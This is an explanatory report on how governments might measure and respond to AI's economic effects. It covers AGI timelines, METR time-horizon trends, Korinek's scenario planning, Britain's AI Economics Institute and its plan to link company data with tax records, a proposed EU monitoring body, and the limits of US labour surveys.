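# Institutions for Managing the Economic Transition to AGI

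## What a fast economic change demands of governments

The economic transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the period in which AI systems would come to do most of the cognitive work that people now do for pay. Forecasters disagree about whether it will happen, when it will start and how long it will last. Governments would have to manage it with statistical offices, tax systems, benefit agencies and treaties built for slower changes. A few governments have founded new institutions to help, and economists, officials and AI companies have proposed others. Some of these bodies measure AI's effects on the economy, while others get help to workers or coordinate between countries.

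AGI here means AI able to do essentially all cognitive work at or above human level. Definitions vary, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive sometimes mean different things by it. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Software that automated only programming and office administration might be transformative without being AGI, and AGI might change the economy little if it cost more to run than the workers it could replace.

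Newspapers often confuse AI exposure, AI adoption and displacement. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks and a current model could handle six, the job's exposure is 60%, even if the employer has never bought the software. AI adoption is the actual use of AI by firms and workers. Displacement is the loss of a job or hours because AI does the work. The same bookkeeper might use AI every day and take on more clients without being displaced.

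Even exposure to AI has no agreed measure. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison of five measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Two are based on how workers use the chatbots Claude and Copilot. The other three, which rely on expert judgement, ChatGPT's rating of its own usefulness, and the skills employers list in job advertisements, give systematically higher estimates. The five disagree most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs people worry about most. A ministry that sent retraining money to "highly exposed" occupations would get a different list from each measure.

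The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to owners of capital. Governments have a practical reason to watch it because payroll taxes and most income tax come from wages.

### Observe, analyse, decide, deliver

Policy capacity is a government's ability to observe a change, analyse it, decide on a response and carry the response out. If insurers start using AI to process claims and cut their clerks' hours, some office first has to notice the fall in hours, from a survey or payroll tax returns. The government then has to work out whether AI caused the fall, since high interest rates or moving the work abroad could have the same effect. Next, somebody with legal authority and a budget has to decide whether to pay benefits for longer, subsidise wages or do nothing. Finally, the money or training has to reach the clerks.

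These steps run mostly one after another, so their delays add up. If the survey takes three months to publish, the analysis six, the legislation twelve and the new benefit system another six, help arrives 27 months after the hours fell. Publishing the survey in one month instead of three would only reduce the total to 25 months, so faster statistics help little if the later steps remain slow.

One remedy is an automatic trigger, a rule that legislators write in advance to start or expand a policy when an indicator crosses a threshold. This lets them decide at a calmer time. It also makes accurate measurement more important, because spending then depends on a single indicator.

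Weak administrative systems can also distort a government's choice of policy. In March 2020 members of the US Congress wanted unemployment benefits that replaced each worker's lost wages. Many states' computer systems could not calculate a separate top-up for each worker at short notice, so Congress added a flat $600 a week, and many claimants received more than their old pay.

A single government can do much of this alone, such as paying claims clerks, but it struggles when the cause or the remedy lies abroad. The frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, operate from a handful of countries. Most governments would therefore see workers displaced by systems whose developers they cannot inspect and whose usage records they do not hold. A country that taxes AI heavily on its own may lose the firms that use it to a neighbour.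 And if governments ever agree to limit some dangerous kind of AI, each will want proof that the others are complying, which no national statistical office can supply.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a public statement that governments should start preparing, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, organised the statement. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* noted.

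Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and Korinek is on leave at Anthropic. People inside those companies see new systems before anyone else. They also gain if the public believes their products will remake the economy.

The text argues that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could drive an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. The text concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now, both to understand the economics of transformative AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

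The signatories propose no specific agency or law. Poets&Quants (2026) noted the lack of policy prescriptions, and Axios attributed the breadth of the signatures to the text's vagueness. Cunningham compared the profession's position to driving in fog. This comparison fits the call for more research better than the call for guardrails.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the idea absurd. The signatories, he wrote, wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate who signed, thinks the purpose of acting is to steer the technology. In his view, the companies' pursuit of AGI amounts to an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work.

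Cochrane's objection is strong against a government that tries to pick which AI products companies should build, because officials would have to know beforehand which ones will complement workers. It is much weaker against quicker payroll data or a benefits office that can change a formula in a week, because neither requires a theory of where AI is heading. The history of steam gives some support to both sides. Nobody directed the development of the steam engine, but Parliament did appoint factory inspectors in 1833, more than sixty years after James Watt's patent. Korinek worries that governments may have only a few years to respond to AI, where they had decades to respond to steam, so that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

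### How large and how soon

Many economists expect something much milder. A month before the statement, The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The sample is small, and net figures leave out turnover. An economy could lose ten million jobs and gain ten million others with no net change, while its benefit offices dealt with ten million people. Still, the answers are a reason not to treat mass unemployment as the default. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarized the evidence so far as showing no widespread displacement but a widening employment gap for young workers.

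Forecasts of timing differ even more. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its estimates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI researchers so capable that a company would rather keep only them than only the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

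Their main new evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Even some people who take the danger seriously think the AI Futures Project has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

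Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. One might predict when AI will beat nine in ten professionals at every desk job, while another predicts when it will beat the top experts at the same jobs. The second may name a later year even if both agree about how fast AI is improving.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how forecasters extrapolate trends. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind its measurements of AI progress pointed to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model. The parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of ability becomes. Changing it moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate its value.

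### Korinek's scenarios

Korinek proposed a way to plan amid this much disagreement well before the statement. His December 2023 article in the IMF's magazine, *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, sets out three scenarios instead of a single forecast. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI automates some tasks, workers move to others, and wages keep growing with productivity. AGI arrives in about 20 years (around 2043) in the baseline scenario and in about five (around 2028) in the aggressive one. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a year before AGI arrives in the aggressive scenario.

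The economics behind the scenarios comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. They divide all work into tasks and rank the tasks by complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as technology improves. If the ranking has a long enough tail of ever harder tasks, some tasks always remain beyond machines, people keep moving up to them, and wages can rise for ever. If the complexity of human work has a ceiling instead, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse towards what a machine costs for the same job. Wages can fall earlier than that if automation frees workers faster than investment supplies the capital they need to be productive. Neither outcome can be ruled out, because nobody can inspect the top of the ranking in advance.

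A government that planned only for 2043, the date in the baseline scenario, would have nothing ready if the change came in 2028, as in the aggressive scenario. If it planned only for 2028, it might overhaul its tax system for a change that never came. A plan for 2035 would be seven years late in the aggressive scenario and eight years early in the baseline one. Korinek therefore proposes a portfolio of plans. It includes measures worth having in every scenario, such as faster data and benefit systems that officials can reprogram quickly. It also includes low-cost preparation for the extreme cases, such as a draft law that legislators could pass within days and an agreed list of signs that would justify passing it. Mowshowitz reaches much the same view with a rougher argument that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes without major change.

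The method still requires some forecasting. A finance minister has to choose how much to spend on preparing for each scenario, and that choice implies a judgment about how likely each one is, even if nobody writes it down. The future may also match none of the three scenarios.

Within those limits, a planner can stress-test a policy, much as bank supervisors check whether a bank would survive a severe recession without predicting that one will happen. For example, unemployment insurance funded by a payroll tax stays funded under business as usual, because the claims clerks who lose their jobs find other work within months and contributions refill the fund. With AGI in 20 years, people stay unemployed for longer and the wage bill eventually shrinks, but legislators have time to find another source of money. With AGI in five years, claims surge while contributions collapse, and the fund runs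 out of money in the months when it has most to pay. A standing power to draw on general taxation would fix this weakness, and it would cost little if the fast scenario never came.

### What a year's delay costs

A government has to observe which scenario is unfolding, and official observations come late. METR's "time horizon" can be used to quantify the delay. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

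If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of L months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a statistic published a year late describes systems that could complete tasks only about a tenth as long as those today's systems can complete.

| Delay before publication | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
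|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Two years | 11 times | about 100 times |

On these figures, a one-year delay now sets a government back about as far as a two-year delay did on the older trend. The measurements are imprecise. In January METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That elevenfold range is larger than a year of growth, so the trend across many models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

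This does not mean that AI's economic effect has grown tenfold in a year. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, and much work needs higher reliability. METR's January note gives 98% as an example of the reliability some tasks need before automating them is worthwhile. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. Models' judgement lags too. When METR's researchers had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

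AI agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, even inside the AI companies. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. That is fast progress, but it puts their horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at around two hours, whereas Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks. For the stricter standard of 80% success, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculated horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, some 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores would predict. Part of that gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes generally skilled people, and a specialist would finish many of the same tasks sooner.

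Economists use a 1978 result by Charles Hulten to estimate how AI's abilities affect output. As a first approximation, the productivity gain equals the share of costs that goes to tasks AI can do, times the fraction of those tasks where firms use it, times the cost saving on each. In an invented example where these figures are 40%, 25% and 20%, the gain is 2%. If AI becomes able to complete tasks ten times longer, and this raises the first figure to 55% while adoption and savings stay the same, the gain rises to 2.75%, an increase of less than one percentage point.

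If Korinek and Suh's ceiling exists, the last stretch of automation would affect wages far more than the earlier stretches. Statistics also go out of date at different speeds. A year-old exposure score may be badly outdated because it depends directly on what the models can do, whereas adoption changes only as fast as firms buy software and reorganise their work.

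## The UK's AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute is a British government research body that studies how AI is affecting jobs, productivity and growth. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced plans for it in a statement to Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and it opened on 8 June. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) own it jointly. In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (UK government, 2026), ministers call it the first government-backed institute of its kind in the world.

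The Institute's chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. A director and a chief economist are to work under him, and the government has promised an advisory board drawn from universities, business and labour market institutions. The Institute also absorbed DSIT's Future of Work Unit, which brought contacts with trade unions and a data partnership with LinkedIn.

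The Institute is small. In October 2026 Reeves's successor, John Healey, gave it an extra £23 million over three years, or just under £8 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry, which presumably includes money the Institute already had. The founding paper describes a "focused team" of civil servants and outside specialists but gives no headcount. If each post cost £100,000 a year with overheads, £10 million would pay for 100 people and leave nothing for buying data or commissioning research. The Treasury expects the Institute to support research with other countries during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and there is a proposal to open it to the rest of the G7.

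### Evidence and scenarios

The AI Economics Institute (2026) describes two functions in its prospectus: to build and analyse evidence, and to develop models and scenarios.

The Institute's evidence work responds to its concern that most current estimates of AI's economic effect rely on exposure scores. The Institute wants to know who is adopting AI in Britain and how deeply, whether it raises productivity, and how it affects workers' tasks and wages. It also plans to study how the gains are divided between capital and labour, and what AI means for a country that is strong in services and a net importer of AI.

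The scenario work examines the assumptions in economic models. Economists modelling AI and growth have to assume how fast firms adopt the technology, how easily they can replace workers with software, how quickly displaced workers find other jobs, and how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper. They have little data on any of these, and changing one assumption can change the results a lot. The Institute plans to work with the Bank of England and others to test how much each assumption matters. Korinek's three scenarios differ mainly in whether and when AGI arrives. The Institute also wants scenarios that vary how fast firms adopt AI and how the economy adjusts, so that planners could ask, for example, what happens if AGI takes 20 years but displaced workers need five years to find new jobs.

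British ministers already have very different forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. In November 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce, a business lobby, published modelling in which widespread adoption raises GDP by more than 10% by the end of 2031, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). Its moderate scenario gives about 2%. AI raises productivity by 57% across 12% of work tasks in the widespread-adoption scenario, and by 35% across 4% of tasks in the moderate one. Multiplying each pair, roughly following Hulten's rule, gives 6.8% and 1.4%, so the model must include another source of growth, perhaps extra investment. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster of the public finances, expects AI to add only 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links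 Corporate Data with Tax Records*. That comes to about 1% over five years.

Anthropic researched both of the Chambers' adoption scenarios. A government without its own modelling team would have to take such assumptions from a company that sells AI, or find a university willing to produce alternatives by a minister's deadline.

The Institute does not set policy. The government says that departments are responsible for decisions and that the Institute exists to give them better and quicker evidence. The separation also helps keep that evidence impartial, since economists who had recommended a retraining scheme would have a reason to find that it worked. Companies might also share more information with a body that cannot propose a tax on them.

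The separation also limits how much time the Institute can save. In the insurance clerks' case, even if it cut the nine months of survey and analysis to three, the clerks would still wait 21 months for help. The Institute could save more time by supplying the indicator for an automatic trigger.

### The data plan

The Institute's data plan has several stages. Its staff first write down what data they need and why, and set legal, ethical and security rules for holding them. They then identify the statistics, surveys and administrative data that the state already has, and look for gaps. Private data, including records of how people use AI models, could fill some of the gaps. Staff next link public and private records. The results would feed dashboards for government departments, broken down by region, sector and demographic group.

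Two public bodies hold most of the official records. Employers report staff pay to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, every payday. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the main surveys of businesses and households. The founding paper contains only a promise to "explore what data could be made available" from the two, so the Institute opened without guaranteed access to either body's data.

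Tax returns matter more now that fewer people answer surveys. In 2023 the response rate for the Labour Force Survey, the main source for British unemployment figures, fell so low that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended some estimates based on it. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK*, the new Institute will need robust data to be effective, and the ONS should bring commercial data into its core statistics faster.

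Surveys can still measure adoption. DSIT found that 32% of British businesses used at least one AI technology in 2026, up from 16% in 2025, according to ABC Money. Half of the adopters said their productivity had risen, though the gains were generally modest, and only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations. These answers don't show whether firms now employ fewer people.

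Companies supply some of the missing detail under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). They commit to giving the Institute aggregated data on their use of AI, which may include case studies and how they are supporting staff and redesigning processes. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* listed 33 signatories at launch. The agreement now lists 37, including BT, HSBC, Rolls-Royce and National Grid. The signatories are due to meet again after six months, around 8 December 2026, to review progress and plan the next phase.

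The companies decide what to share, and the government does not expect them to share anything sensitive or proprietary. The signatories are not a cross-section of British business, and they include no care home operator, builder or restaurant chain. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Salesforce sell AI products, and Accenture and Multiverse earn money by helping other firms adopt them. The Chambers of Commerce and techUK are lobby groups.

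In a separate joint statement, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share insights about AI use across the British economy, building on data and analysis they already publish. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June 2026. The statement does not specify any dataset or a date for handing one over. Each company can see which tasks its tools are used for, but only among its own customers. The usage statistics they publish also generally leave out enterprise accounts, according to Head Topics. An insurer's claims software would normally run on such an account.

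### Linking company data to tax records

Johnson has called a link between company data and government records the holy grail of economic analysis, according to Head Topics. AI companies know how people use their products but have no payroll records. HMRC has those records and a register of businesses, but no systematic record of which businesses use AI. Linking the two sets of data would let researchers see which jobs are disappearing and which are growing at firms that use AI.

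Calder Mutual is an imagined insurer in Leeds with 1,000 employees, 400 of whom process claims. All the numbers in this example are invented. In March 2027 Calder installs an AI system that reads each claim and drafts a decision. Calder reports the date and the change in its process to the Institute. The AI company that supplies the model reports that Calder's use rises steeply through the spring.

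HMRC's records show that 110 people leave Calder's payroll over the next 12 months and 50 join, so the total falls to 940. Eighty of the leavers appear on another employer's payroll within six months. The other 30 may have retired, become self-employed, moved abroad or lost their jobs and not found another, and benefit records could identify some of those still looking for work.

Calder might have lost some of these 60 jobs without AI, so researchers compare it with similar insurers that did not install AI, whose payrolls fell by 2% over the same 12 months. At that rate Calder would have lost 20 jobs without AI, so the researchers attribute the remaining 40 to the new system. This assumes that Calder's payroll would otherwise have fallen at the same rate as its rivals'. If Calder bought the software because it was already losing customers, its payroll would have fallen faster than theirs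 anyway. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the firms' payrolls moved together before March 2027.

Finding out which jobs changed takes more work. British payroll returns include pay and dates of birth but no occupation, so HMRC can see that Calder's new staff are older and better paid than those who left, but not what they do. Calder's own records, or an ONS survey that asks about occupations, could show that the firm had stopped hiring trainee clerks and started hiring claims investigators. If Calder had also cancelled a contract with a call centre in Hull, the resulting job losses would appear in the call centre's payroll returns, and researchers looking only at Calder would miss them.

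All of this requires researchers to know that Calder in the company data is the same firm as Calder in the tax records. Under the adoption agreement, the data will be "aggregated and anonymised". If that means only that Calder removes its employees' names and adds up the figures, researchers can still match the two. If Calder's figures arrive without its name, or pooled with those of other firms, nobody can match them to a payroll. The ONS already handles a similar problem by replacing names with codes before approved researchers see the records. The Institute could do the same, but signatories would have to agree to identify themselves to whoever assigns the codes.

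### A model for testing AI, applied to the economy

The government modelled the Institute on its AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 and tests AI models before their release. The Security Institute showed that a specialist unit inside government could hire technical staff from outside the civil service and work quickly. The founding paper promises the new Institute a similar mix of staff. The Security Institute has far more money, with an extra £120 million in the October package.

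Staff at the Security Institute can test a model repeatedly, but economists at the new Institute cannot experiment on the labour market in this way. Although they plan some studies of their own on what happens when firms adopt AI, they mostly have to wait for employers, tax officials and AI companies to create records, then negotiate access to them.

The Institute appears to have published no research findings by early December 2026. Its public papers are its founding documents, all dated 8 June. Six months is a short time to hire staff and agree terms for tax data, but on METR's recent trend, the length of task that AI systems can complete roughly triples in that time. The public may not see everything the Institute finds, because it has promised to publish "selected analysis" and is building its dashboards for government departments.

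### Who controls the evidence

A firm that volunteers data can leave out the fact that it has just replaced a third of its clerks, and firms with better news have more reason to sign up. Johnson said in November, according to a Head Topics summary, that Anthropic and OpenAI had turned down no data requests and that executives had shared confidential information about changes to roles and wages. This is encouraging, but it shows little about how the companies would respond to an awkward request. The voluntary agreements were at least ready on launch day, whereas a law to compel disclosure might have taken a year or more.

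The Institute can count jobs from tax records because companies must report their payrolls. Companies can choose what to disclose about AI, so the Institute needs their goodwill to learn which of them use it and how. It could reduce this reliance on volunteers by linking DSIT's adoption survey to the same payroll records, since the survey also reaches firms that have not signed any agreement.

The two government departments that own the Institute have an interest in what it finds. The government launched it at a summit on AI adoption, alongside more than £200 million of support meant to make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. Johnson had been a government AI Ambassador since November 2025, with a brief that included "accelerating adoption", according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*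 (2025). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has suggested that successful adoption could decide whether the government keeps its budget surplus or has to cut spending. Evidence that AI was raising productivity only slightly, or destroying jobs quickly, would be awkward for both departments.

Johnson has spoken openly about AI's risks to workers, saying in July that its likely default was to replace many people who do relatively routine tasks, including office workers at the start of their careers (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*). His adoption brief also included making sure that the benefits were broadly shared. Being close to ministers has practical advantages too. A university team would be freer to publish, but it would have to apply for tax data from outside government and might struggle to get a Chancellor's attention.

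The Treasury is already considering how to tax AI, according to *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟* ("Do robots pay taxes?"), an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz about a Daily Telegraph report. Officials, economists and academics are discussing the options as part of the Institute's work. The options include moving some of the tax burden from wages to capital, and taxing the ownership or operation of AI systems. The talks are at an early stage and the government has decided nothing, but they may still make companies think harder about what they volunteer.

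Parliament protected the independence of the OBR and the ONS by law. The founding paper offers the Institute "autonomy", a weaker safeguard because ministers can withdraw it without asking Parliament. The Institute could make its findings harder to suppress by announcing publication dates in advance, as the ONS does, so that people would notice if a finding did not appear.

The Institute also relies on data from the companies whose effects it studies. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose if the government decided that AI destroys enough jobs to justify a tax. They have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to another government project, a new AI biosecurity laboratory. The industry seems comfortable with the Institute. techUK, a trade association that signed the adoption agreement, welcomed the extra funding in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The number of sources gives the Institute some protection,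 because four rival AI companies, LinkedIn and several dozen employers would find it difficult to slant their data in the same direction, and payroll records offer a check on all of them.

Privacy is a harder problem, because stronger protection makes the data less useful. British law makes it a crime for HMRC staff to disclose identifiable taxpayer information without authority, and removing names does not always hide a taxpayer's identity. If Leeds had only one large insurer, a table of insurance payrolls by city would reveal that firm's staffing. Statisticians suppress such figures, so the Institute loses detail about the places where one employer's decision matters most. AI usage logs are even more sensitive, since a clerk's prompts might contain a customer's medical history. The Institute would not need the prompts, because monthly counts of tasks by firm would be enough for an estimate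 like the one for Calder.

Companies also worry that HMRC might use what they tell the economists to check their tax bills. A rule that identifiable data may pass from HMRC to the Institute but never back would deal with this. The prospectus includes a commitment to "robust legal, ethical and security standards" but no details yet.

### The proposal for an EU counterpart

The European Union has no equivalent body. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes one, drawing on a workshop that two think tanks, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, held in Brussels in June 2026. Economists, civil servants and civil society groups ranked indicators for Europe to watch and gave four the highest priority. They warned that these vary greatly in reliability and in how firmly anyone can attribute a change to AI.

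| Priority indicator | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for junior jobs | Employers hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone | High interest rates also reduce hiring |
| AI exposure and adoption by occupation | Where AI could do the work, and where people use it | Exposure measures disagree, and adoption figures rely on self-reporting |
| Changes in firm structure due to AI | Smaller teams or fewer layers of management | Researchers must first establish that AI was the cause |
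| Labour share of GDP | Income moving from workers to owners of capital | It moves slowly and has many other causes |

A fall in junior vacancies would probably give the earliest warning, as at Calder, where the firm stopped hiring trainees. The labour share would matter most to a finance ministry but would be a poor early warning, since it might take years to distinguish a real fall from ordinary fluctuations.

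Goodger and Wierzbicka want the new body to sit in the European Commission's employment directorate, DG EMPL, and to work with the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, and its AI Office. It would publish live dashboards in place of infrequent reports. They also want a legal duty on AI companies to give researchers access to usage data, whereas Britain has so far relied on the companies' consent. They argue that only the AI providers hold reliable figures on use, and that these companies benefit when people assume AI's spread through the workplace is inevitable.

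A legal duty would produce more reliable data than the British agreements, but it would take longer to arrive and companies could contest it in court. It would also solve only half of the linking problem, because DG EMPL has no payroll records and the EU has 27 national tax administrations, whereas HMRC covers the whole of the UK. DG EMPL would need each country to release its records in a compatible form to repeat the Calder exercise across Europe. Placing the work in the employment directorate would put the evidence closer to officials who work on training and labour law than to those who run budgets, roughly the reverse of the British arrangement.

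The Commission has made a more modest commitment. In a recent review of the European Pillar of Social Rights, the EU's principles on work and welfare, it promised a high-level expert group on AI and the labour market. The group is to develop scenarios of AI's long-term effects, similar to the British Institute's, and identify better tools for monitoring and early warning. The Commission would still have to decide who builds the tools and whether AI companies must supply the data to run them.

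## US labour statistics and the plans to update them for AI

The United States has several long-running national surveys of work but no operating counterpart to Britain's AI Economics Institute. Since 2025, officials and members of Congress have been trying to use these surveys to gather information about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Department of Labor, and the Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, run most of them.

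### What each survey can detect

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which Census Bureau interviewers carry out for BLS. The survey covers roughly 60,000 households a month, according to *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI’s Workforce Impacts*, a proposal for new AI questions from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Interviewers ask who had a job in the week containing the 12th of the month, who was looking for one, and what occupation each person works in. They also record ages, so the survey could show job losses among young programmers separately from those among other workers.

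A survey would detect job losses in a single occupation only if they were large or lasted a long time. If interviewers reached 60,000 workers in a country with about 160 million, about 94 of them would belong to an occupation that employs 250,000. If AI then removed a tenth of that occupation's jobs, the interviewers would find about nine fewer workers in it, and chance alone moves a count that small by about ten. Statisticians would have to pool many months of interviews before they could be confident that the fall was real.

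The monthly jobs total comes from a separate survey of employers, Current Employment Statistics. It covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites, according to *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by BLS economists Manning and Mance. BLS publishes the national figures, with detail by industry, at the beginning of the following month. Employers report head counts, hours and pay, but not occupations, so if an insurer replaced ten claims clerks with ten software engineers, its employment figure would stay the same.

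A third monthly source, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), covers vacancies, hires, resignations and layoffs. If one firm with 1,000 staff lays off 60 people and another lets 60 leave without replacing them, both end up with 940 staff, but JOLTS would record layoffs at the first and a drop in hiring at the second. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the figures for young workers in fields exposed to AI were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. JOLTS cannot settle that, because BLS does not break its results down by occupation or collect the reasons for layoffs.

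The Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses about AI since 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. About 18% of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks at the end of 2025, up from about 10% a few months earlier, but most of the increase came from a change in wording. The survey had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, such as a plumber using a chatbot to write advertisements. Anyone tracking US adoption has to treat the periods before and after the change as separate series.

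Surveys of workers give a different figure from surveys of firms. In a Federal Reserve survey released in May, 25% of employed Americans had used generative AI at work in the previous month, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI adoption metrics miss the human factor*. Both results can be right, because large firms employ more people and are more likely to adopt AI, some workers use chatbots without their managers knowing, and the worker survey covers a month rather than two weeks.

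BLS plans to add its own AI questions to the American Time Use Survey for two years, starting in January 2027. Interviewers for this survey take one person through the previous 24 hours, activity by activity. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*, the questions will cover whether people use AI tools, for which tasks, how use varies between demographic groups and occupations, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. No other federal survey connects AI use to a record of a whole day. With enough responses, researchers could see whether accountants who use AI finish work earlier or just prepare more tax returns.

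Few of the diaries will come from accountants, though. About 8,000 people a year take part in the survey, and perhaps 5,000 of them have jobs, an average of fewer than ten in each of more than 500 occupations. BLS usually publishes each year's data the following summer, so results for the first full year would come out around the middle of 2028, some 18 months after the interviews begin. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. The diaries look more useful as a baseline for long-run changes in working life than as a warning system.

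The Foundation for American Innovation would rather include three short questions in the household survey every month, including whether workers use generative AI for work and how often. This would produce results sooner and from a much larger sample, but it would also lengthen an interview that more and more households refuse.

American researchers can also use payroll records, but these are slower than Britain's. Employers report workers' wages to state unemployment insurance agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau combines these records to link workers to firms. On 5 November 2026 it updated one of the programme's products, a map of where people live and work, with data for 2024, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). In 2024 the best AI models could reliably complete software tasks that took minutes, whereas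 public models can now manage tasks that take many hours. Most states also don't collect workers' occupations with their wages. Palagashvili urged senators to add occupations to the records, so that economists could see which jobs at a firm were growing or shrinking.

### Fewer answers and fewer staff

Response rates for all federal household surveys have been falling for years, according to the Census Bureau. In the early 2010s about nine in ten households answered the Current Population Survey, and by 2025 only about two in three did. The employer survey's response rate fell from around 60% before the pandemic to a little over 40%, and that of JOLTS from around 60% to about a third. Interviewers now have to make more contacts to reach the sample they need, and Newsroom America reports that they also face rising labour and travel costs. The Census Bureau and BLS have been working on a redesign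 of the Current Population Survey since 2023, and the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled a public briefing on it for 10 November.

A smaller sample makes the figures noisier. A more serious problem arises if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. Suppose true unemployment is 5%, and 68% of people with jobs answer but only 60% of the unemployed do. The survey would then put unemployment at about 4.4%. BLS adjusts the answers to match the population by age, sex and race, but it has no independent count of the unemployed to adjust them by. If AI displaced a group that was already reluctant to answer, the published rate would understate the resulting unemployment.

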